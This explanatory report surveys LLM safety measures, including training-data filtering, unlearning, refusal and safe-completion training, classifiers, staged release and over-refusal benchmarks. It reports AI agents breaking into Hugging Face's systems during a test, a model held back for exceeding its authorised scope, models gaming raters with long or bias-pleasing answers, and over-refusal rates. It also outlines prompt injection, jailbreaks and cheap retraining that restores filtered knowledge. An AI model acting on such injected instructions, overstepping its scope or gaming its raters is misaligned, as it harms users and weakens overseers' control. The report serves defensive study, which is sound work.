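# Safety measures for large language models before and after release, and what each gains and costs

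## What are the interventions, and which come before release?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Current models also write code, search the web and operate other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on what these systems can do and how developers manage the risks. It reports that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week.

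Some capabilities of large language models are dual-use, meaning they serve legitimate work but can also be used for harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software can help an engineer fix them or a criminal exploit them. Interventions (or measures) are anything developers do to a model, its surroundings or its users' access to reduce harm. A safeguard is an intervention that stops or limits harmful use of a capability the model has. A filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses is a safeguard. Deleting papers on those viruses from the training data is an intervention but not a safeguard, because it aims to keep the model from acquiring the capability at all.

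Safety measures can be divided into those that come before a model's release and those that come after, though how well this works depends on what counts as release.

### How a developer makes and serves a model

Developers first collect text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful content, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of its network acts on the next. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been specifically trained in what to refuse.

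Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then have people or other AI systems rate its answers so that further training can reward the better ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

The model then becomes part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. A developer can replace a filter in the system without retraining the model, but changing what the model has learned takes more training.

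Pre-deployment measures come before anyone outside the developer can use the model, and post-deployment measures come after. The developer's own staff are often the first users, and Bengio and colleagues' report counts this internal use as deployment too. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls: a chat application, a programming interface for other companies' software, or sometimes a service for further training. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them.

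### Release in steps

How carefully a developer releases a model depends partly on its test results. Some tests measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means they have. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack with and without the model. Suppose 2 in 20 novices succeed with a search engine alone and 5 in 20 succeed with a search engine and the model. The uplift is then 15 percentage points, regardless of how impressive the model's answers look. Many developers set in advance a level of capability that they consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards, and a model that reaches it has to go through more steps before public release.

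OpenAI's releases in 2026 show how many steps a release can involve. In June it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relayed a report that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

OpenAI began taking safety measures for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, well before customers had access. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, this roughly means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the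 rating and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. It released Astra two days later, but planned to open the advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to a wider programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes an evaluation of the model's behaviour that can block its use inside the company.

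Developers can also release different versions of the same model to different groups. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a secondary source that compiles the companies' own announcements, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and is available only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some business customers. Whether a measure came "before release" therefore depends on which capability the developer released, and to whom.

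Successive versions make it even harder to separate measures taken before release from those taken after. A developer may be watching one version in public use while it tests the next, and what it learns from the first can change how it trains the second. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, days before the current one came out. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and by then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it had resumed training its most capable systems with their internet access cut off. Release is close to a single moment only for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

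### Where the harm comes from

The kind of harm also affects which measures need to be in place early. In deliberate misuse, a person uses the model to do damage, for instance by having it write malicious code. While outsiders have no access to the model, this would require theft or a malicious employee, so most of the danger begins with release.

Harm to the user is different because it can happen without anyone intending it. A model may give misleading medical advice or flatter a user who has a bad plan (researchers call this sycophancy). Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of users of AI "companion" applications show signs of increased loneliness. A filter that looks for forbidden requests may miss these harms. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra describes severe cases in which the risk comes from the broader context of a conversation rather than an explicit request. It also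 describes separate boundaries for users under 18.

The remaining source is the model's own unwanted actions. These became a practical concern with agents, systems that use tools to pursue a goal with little human oversight. An agent can do damage as soon as it has tools, which may be during training or testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model played a key part. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened and later deactivated the model.

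OpenAI has since said, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The company was judging its own safeguards, but if it is right, measures usually classed as "after release" would have been most valuable before release.

The three sources can overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them during an ordinary task may harm the user who assigned it. The distinction is still useful because a measure against one source may do nothing about another. Checking a customer's identity deters some misuse, but it doesn't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions during a test.

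### Five kinds of measure

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) sorts the measures into five kinds, according to how they work. Its members are the companies whose practices it describes, so the list is a better guide to what developers do than to how well the measures work. It concentrates on three severe dangers, which are weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and leaves out most everyday harm to users.

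The earliest interventions limit a model's capabilities. Developers filter the training data so that the model does not learn certain things, or try to remove specific knowledge after training (unlearning). They may also train a specialised model with only the skills its purpose requires. Dual-use knowledge makes this difficult, because the biology that would help one person modify a pathogen also helps another design a vaccine. In 2025 the Forum judged that developers relied more heavily on post-deployment measures, which they could implement and assess more reliably.

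Developers shape a model's behaviour mainly in post-training. The model may keep the dangerous knowledge, but it learns to refuse certain requests and to stay within limits when it acts by itself. The drawback is over-refusal, where the model turns down requests that it should answer. This training happens before release, but it affects every later conversation, and the effect can differ between them. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. The model learns the stricter behaviour before release, and monitoring after release determines which accounts it applies to.

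Detection and intervention measures are the hardest to sort into before and after release. The main tool is the classifier, a smaller automated system that checks whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden area. Some classifiers analyze the text, while others, called probes, analyze the model's internal computations as it produces an answer. Developers build and test classifiers before release, but the classifiers operate once people are using the model, and probes generally need retraining for each new version. When a classifier flags something, the system can block the answer, end the session or pass the case to a human reviewer.

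A classifier can mistakenly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for blocking generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks not directly related to cybersecurity.

Developers can control access before release and for as long as the model is in service. They verify users, offer different levels of access and widen a release in stages. Trusted access means giving verified users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. For example, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, with all approved customers of the same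 programme to follow within weeks. The Forum also counts sandboxing as access control. Sandboxing means running a model in an isolated environment with limited access to networks and files. It restricts what the model can reach, so it can matter from the first training run in which the model has tools.

The last kind of intervention, supporting outside defences, makes the model's possible targets harder to harm without changing the model. Developers can share information about threats or support better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A warning is most useful if it arrives before attackers have similar tools. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. CNA reported on the day of the limited release that Mozilla had begun to issue fixes.

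Developers usually combine several kinds of intervention in layers, so that one may catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, arrange such layers by stage instead, from training through deployment to later monitoring, with society's general ability to withstand harm as the final layer. Their order shows the timing more clearly than the Forum's, which better shows what a developer is changing.

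The Forum's list has gaps, some of them deliberate. It treats testing as a way to check the other measures rather than as a separate measure, and it has no heading for withdrawing a model. It also sets aside the company's own security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes security among the common components. The omission matters because someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring.

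The table below breaks the five kinds into particular measures and adds testing, bans and withdrawal.

| Measure | What it acts on | When it acts | Can the developer change it later? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Training data | Before and during training | Mostly by retraining | Developer; users in dual-use fields |
| Unlearning | Weights | After initial training | Yes, with more training | Users in the affected field |
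| Refusal training | Model's behaviour | Post-training; effect in every answer | Yes, with a new version | People with harmless requests |
| Testing and red-teaming (attacks by friendly testers) | Release decision; other measures | Before release, then repeatedly | Yes | Developer; waiting users |
| Delayed or staged release | Date and circle of users | Around release | Yes, until release | Developer; excluded users |
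| Identity checks and access levels | Users | Before access | Yes | Users' privacy; people without credentials |
| Sandboxing and permissions | Model's tools | Training, testing and use | Yes | Users who want more automation |
| Classifiers | Requests, answers, internal states | During use | Yes | Developer's computing bill; wrongly blocked users |
| Logging and human review | Records of use | During and after use | Yes | Users' privacy; developer's staff |
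| Account bans | Accounts | After suspected misuse | Yes, on appeal | Wrongly banned users |
| Update or withdrawal | Model in service | After release | Yes | Customers who built on the old version |
| Help for outside defenders | Possible targets | Before and after release | Partly; disclosure is permanent | Developer; those who must make repairs |

Flexible measures such as classifiers and monitoring cost the developer money for as long as people use the model, while data filtering costs money mainly during training. Users also lose time to false positives. OpenAI checks for unauthorised behaviour in all of Astra's external work with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

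The entries in the fourth column also hold only for a closed model. Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and anyone with the skill can train the model to stop refusing. Even with a closed model, a block may only cause displacement, where the activity moves to another model, account, method or target.

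## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model?

Developers who filter the training data hope that the model will never learn a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, a post introducing its experiments, the non-profit research group EleutherAI writes that a model that does not know how to make a bomb, for example, is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses a question.

### How a filter works

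*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that post, describes its filter in unusual detail. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (another name for weights), some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

Testing a model for real weapons knowledge is itself hazardous, so the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The experiment therefore shows whether a filter can keep a stand-in for dangerous knowledge out of a model.

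The next step was a keyword search. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents on the topic, and a program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. More than 91% of the training documents had fewer and went straight into the training set.

Keywords also catch harmless text, since a page on food hygiene may mention pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents to review the text that the keywords flagged. In the final phase of pretraining, the keywords flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those. The screening used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

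Developers can then delete the flagged documents or rewrite them. O'Brien and colleagues deleted them and repeated a little of the remaining text, so that every model still trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also tried adding false biology written by another model, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This did not clearly improve on deletion alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

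Guessing was also a problem when the researchers tested what the models still knew. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test and showed no apparent loss on general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense.

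### How much the models fail to learn

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker result. Filtering text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. By that measure, the unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to begin with, and the filtered model kept two thirds of it.

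Their comparison of classifiers is perhaps more useful. A large model that judged each text against written rules did best on test documents. But when they added it as a second check on a classifier that needs less compute, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents in the test. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

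Deleting whole documents also discards harmless text when only a few sentences are dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their models had up to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them.

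At the largest size, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is further training of a finished model that aims to disrupt its internal processing of one topic without changing how it processes anything else. This is much cheaper than a new pretraining run, and a developer can do it after discovering that a model contains dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a method called circuit breaking, which did slightly better on the multiple-choice test.

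Unlearning often seems to suppress knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which at most a few hundred steps of further training undid unlearning. In their own experiment, circuit breaking quickly became ineffective when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, with no special biology material. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training. A business that further trains a model on its own documents could therefore undo unlearning by accident.

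### What it takes to put the knowledge back

Someone can try to restore the missing knowledge by training a filtered model on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, more than ten times as many as models with only post-training protection. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that this much training would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already has a suitable dataset.

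The main obstacle to restoring knowledge removed from a model may be getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and that actually dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. This protection is weaker where the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences from a public database, excluding those from viruses, and then restored the lost ability by training on the excluded sequences. Restoring it in the largest model cost at most about $80.

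Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtered knowledge harder to restore by also suppressing it during pretraining. After every 50 normal pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had removed. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their largest model then needed about 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Even so, that text amounted to only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

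| Experiment | Largest model | Removed from pretraining | Effect on other abilities | Further training to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 8.42% of documents | None observed on unrelated subjects | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Amount not given | No significant loss at the chosen threshold | Not tested |
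| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical tokens | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (proteins) | Viral proteins and close relatives | Almost none on non-viral proteins | $47–79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Documents with 20% of tokens, plus suppression | Some loss in biology | 2.09 million tokens |

The last column cannot be used to rank the methods, because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when their model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether theirs could answer questions on a narrower subject. The table does support the more limited conclusion that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but that anyone with the right data and modest skill can undo the filtering. Its resistance to retraining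 matters mostly for open-weight models, since outsiders cannot freely retrain closed ones.

### When to begin

Developers can also use pretraining to influence how a model behaves. They can rewrite harmful text so that it keeps the useful facts but explains the danger, or turn it into examples of requests being refused. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to introduce this material. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the safety material after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens. They trained another model only on safe text.

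The answer depended on how the finished model generated text. When the models sampled from the most likely next tokens, as most systems do, those that began at 20 or 60 percent were the least likely to continue a harmful request, and the model trained only on safe text was the most likely. The differences were clearest after further training on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training. After that training, the model that began at about 20 percent remained safest.

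Sam and colleagues also tested SafeBeam, a safety-aware method of generating text. They inserted a special tag into harmful training text so that the model learned to predict the tag near such content. SafeBeam writes several continuations in parallel and drops those most likely to be followed by the tag. With this method, starting at 0 percent generally gave the safest results, probably because SafeBeam depends on how reliably the model connects the tag with harmful content, and an early start gives the model more training on that connection. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag, and the researchers suggest that safety training may work better for it once the model has learned general language skills.

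The one exception was that SafeBeam held up much better with a start at 20 or 60 percent when the researchers searched by computer for strings of text that would make the model comply.

A developer that runs a closed model can apply SafeBeam to every answer, which gives it some reason to introduce safety material early in training. People who download a model can switch to ordinary sampling, which favours introducing the material later. One weakness of the experiment is that models given safety material earlier also see more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. General ability changed little, with average scores between 35.6% and 37.2%.

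Glarou and Jaggi tested the same three starting points for suppressing medical knowledge. Later starts generally made the knowledge harder to restore. In a model with 521 million parameters, however, starting immediately kept about 85% of that benefit and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. They suggest that larger models separate medicine from neighbouring subjects earlier in training, so suppression can target it sooner.

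Training only on safe text produced the least safe model in one experiment, while filtering worked well in another. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so deleting them leaves a gap in what the model knows. A model needs no such knowledge to use toxic language or go along with harmful requests, and it may be worse at recognising bad examples if it was trained without them.

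### What a filter costs

Filtering mainly harms legitimate work close to the forbidden topic. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter mostly weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, one filtered model answered a question about dry lips by naming cancer as a possible cause, and others repeated the same word over and over. A developer would still have to train such a model to decline questions in the missing field.

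Classifier errors make the trade-off worse. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more text, but this reduces the model's performance in every area.

Filtering mistakes are also hard to correct after pretraining. If dangerous documents slipped through, the developer has to rely on unlearning or repeat the pretraining. If the filter deleted too much, the developer can train the missing material back in. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues' $80 estimate makes the expense for an attacker doubtful, at least for small models whose missing data is easy to find.

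Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of knowledge, so a developer that wants one version for the public and another for vetted virologists has to pay for two training runs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio. GRAM adds a separate group of artificial neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. Only the virology group learns from training text about virology, and the developer can later delete that group or leave it in for trusted users.

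With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, including at resisting retraining. Those tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its public models.

### Knowledge that comes back by itself

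Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but the model can still use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering, but no combination held up when the model was both retrained and given documents.

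How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may provide only limited extra help. That seems right for isolated facts, but less convincing for a capable model that can combine many papers and explain how to apply them. For a closed model, the same ability can be useful, because the developer can give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents.

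A more fundamental objection is that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from what remains. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models provide some evidence for this. Among the models trained without viral proteins, larger ones were still better at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The improvement with size was about 36% of that in unfiltered models, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. General knowledge of proteins evidently carried over to viral proteins.

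However, the filtered models missed most of the improvement, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Rathi and Radford found the same widening in language models. Some knowledge is also harder to infer. A model may reconstruct a general principle, but it will have difficulty deducing the outcome of a particular laboratory experiment it hasn't read about.

The largest models in these experiments have a few billion parameters, and none is a leading model that can reason at length. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't keep working as models improve.

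The large developers could test this, but they publish little. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that such companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks.

Filtering may still help in a closed system even if leading models can infer what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford argue that a model that has to work out a dangerous answer step by step produces more text for a classifier to catch than one that remembers the answer.

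## What does training a model to refuse achieve, and what does it cost?

Developers who cannot keep dangerous knowledge out of a model can train the model not to share it. They usually combine several training methods, which differ mainly in their signal, meaning the basis on which training favors one answer over another. Each signal tends to produce different kinds of mistakes.

### Learning from examples, preferences and principles

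In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals, but it can learn the wrong lesson from them. After training on many refusals of violent requests, it may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, because the wording is similar.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the answer they prefer from several answers to the same question, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. Developers usually build a separate model to predict people's choices, but a variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

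This signal can reward answers that please people without being good. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may learn to write long answers that score well but have little substance, or to appeal to raters' biases. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) note in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that too much emphasis on harmlessness leads to over-refusal, while too much on helpfulness can let dangerous details through.

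Human comparisons also take a lot of work. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges the answers against a written list of principles, so people no longer have to rate each one. OpenAI's rule-based rewards divide a policy into separate clauses and score an answer on each. Developers can revise written rules more easily than retrain raters. But if the judging model misapplies a principle, it will repeat the error across the whole training run.

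With all these methods, the model learns from the results of applying a policy and may never see the policy itself. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches the policy directly. These reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. To create training examples, OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a request, tells a model to consult it, and records the reasoning and the answer. Another model discards the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples, with the policy removed from the request, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy unprompted.

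The model still had to choose between answering in full and refusing, and it based the choice largely on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical figures in two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The model answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan.

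### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

OpenAI responded to this problem with a method called safe completions, which it built into GPT-5 in 2025. Training is based on whether the answer is safe, whatever the user's intent appears to be. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full and to give only general information where the details would be dangerous. If even general information would be unsafe, it declines, explains why and suggests an alternative.

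During reinforcement learning, automated judges give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward *r* is the product of the two:

*r = h × s*

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and offers a safe alternative might earn 0.5, because the helpfulness score also counts indirect help.

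With this formula, the model could also learn to disclose slightly too much, because minor violations receive a safety score between 0 and 1. An answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety scores 0.63 overall, more than the perfectly safe refusal in the example.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. The old policy required the model to refuse any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy lets the model answer unless doing so would make the harm materially easier to carry out. For example, the model can describe common methods of car thieves in broad terms. It should still refuse if the user clearly states a harmful purpose.

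Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the answers. Safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious, which is the kind of error the reward formula would produce.

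Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the model trained to refuse more helpful in 30%.

The automated helpfulness scores are less convincing, partly because OpenAI was testing its own method. On malicious prompts, safe completions raised the average by more than one point on a four-point scale. But a flat refusal scored 1 and a response with safety advice scored 2, so much of the gain may reflect refusals that explain more.

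The remaining failures were milder, which may be the more important result. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was a newer and more capable model, so the difference can't be attributed to the training method alone. Because the graders judged each answer separately, the experiment doesn't show whether someone could piece together a dangerous procedure from several partial answers, each safe on its own.

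A more cautious approach is to improve only the refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that aims to make refusals more informative and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How much the stated purpose matters

A model that relies on the user's apparent intent is easy to mislead, since users can claim any purpose. In a pilot reported in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI. When it changed the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

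The models fully refused in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal and then provided the content anyway, which a test that checks only for refusal phrases could easily miss. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help that would be hard to find with a web search.

These averages include two open-weight models whose safety training had already been removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without them, the rate of full refusals would rise to about 61%, assuming every model received the same number of prompts.

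Answering someone who claims to be a researcher can be reasonable, because people do study terrorism and a model can't check who they are. The more serious failures are answers that would give real help to an attacker, since the information is just as dangerous when the user claims it is for research. Safe completions target these failures by limiting the detail in the answer.

Refusals also varied by topic. The models refused around 80% of prompts about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. A low rate may be partly reasonable for edged weapons, since much information about knives is ordinary, but it is harder to defend for chemical weapons. Tech Against Terrorism recommends extending refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats, which implies that the models learned to refuse familiar topics better than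 unfamiliar ones.

Each prompt in the pilot was a single question with no follow-up, so the results cannot show what happens when a user argues with a refusal, splits a plan into innocent-looking steps or uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. For this reason, Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum. The pilot also used only English prompts and covered 26 of the 151 misuse cases the organisation had identified.

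A longer conversation can also make a refusal more likely. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* describes a test with linked questions about revenge on bullies, school stabbings, the map of a particular school and where to buy knives nearby. Anthropic's Claude refused to help with the knife question and cited the pattern in the earlier ones. The questions about the map and the knives might have raised no concern if asked separately, so the single-prompt figures could be too high for some attacks and too low for others.

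The pilot also does not measure how often models refuse harmless requests. All its prompts came from terrorist uses, so a model that refused everything would have ranked as the safest. It does not show whether the answers helped anyone carry out an attack, either.

### What safety training does to other abilities

Safety training changes weights that a model also uses for ordinary tasks, so the model may get worse at those tasks. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. These models had already received safety training, so the experiment shows the loss in performance from adding more.

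The researchers' own method, SafeRI, uses a small detector to monitor the answer as the model writes it. When the detector estimates a high risk that the next words will be unsafe, it turns on extra weights that steer the answer towards a safe ending. These weights turn off after eight tokens unless the risk returns. The researchers compared SafeRI with keeping the same weights on all the time and with DPO.

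The table gives their results for the model Qwen3.5-9B. The last column is for XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model scores well by responding correctly to both kinds. XSTest is also one of the five tests in the safety average. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Version of the model | Average of five safety tests | Average of three general tests | XSTest |
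|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.56 | 67.85 | 90.50 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 | 90.50 |
| Additional weights always on | 89.41 | 60.44 | 81.33 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 | 86.89 |

The three versions with more safety training have almost the same average safety score, but their general scores differ by up to 23 points. SafeRI and the always-on version use the same additional weights, so the seven-point gap between their general scores comes from when those weights are active. The always-on version also lost nine points on XSTest while refusing nearly every harmful request in three of the other tests, so it had probably become too quick to refuse.

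Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in the three other models they tested. DPO lowered the general average by 14 to 23 points across the four models, and the always-on weights lowered it by 5 to 16 points.

The researchers were testing their own method, and the results for DPO depend on how well they set it up. A commercial developer would presumably notice a 23-point loss and adjust the training. Smaller differences are hard to interpret. On the smallest model, SafeRI raised the score on one general test by nine points, although it is meant to leave ordinary answers unchanged. Cutting the correction from eight tokens to four should have interfered less with Qwen3.5-9B, but it lowered the general average by almost three points.

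The experiment does show that a developer cannot learn from a safety score alone what the training made worse. Some changes to safety training seem to do little harm to a model's general abilities. To reduce unnecessary refusals, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the parts of refusals in the training examples, for instance by keeping only the explanation of why a request is a problem. Scores on six general tests barely changed. But the paper compares different kinds of safety examples with each other, so all of them could still lower scores relative to no safety training.

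### How to measure over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by counting how many harmless requests a model refuses. XSTest, the first dedicated test, has 250 harmless prompts. OR-Bench, a later test, has 80,000. OR-Bench found that, among 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Both tests predate current models, but researchers still use them.

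The measured over-refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), another language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label. Counting only direct refusals would miss responses that politely avoid the question.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent models rarely comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. According to its 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's later results, gives a figure of 99.78% for Opus 4.5. It also reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. In July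 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

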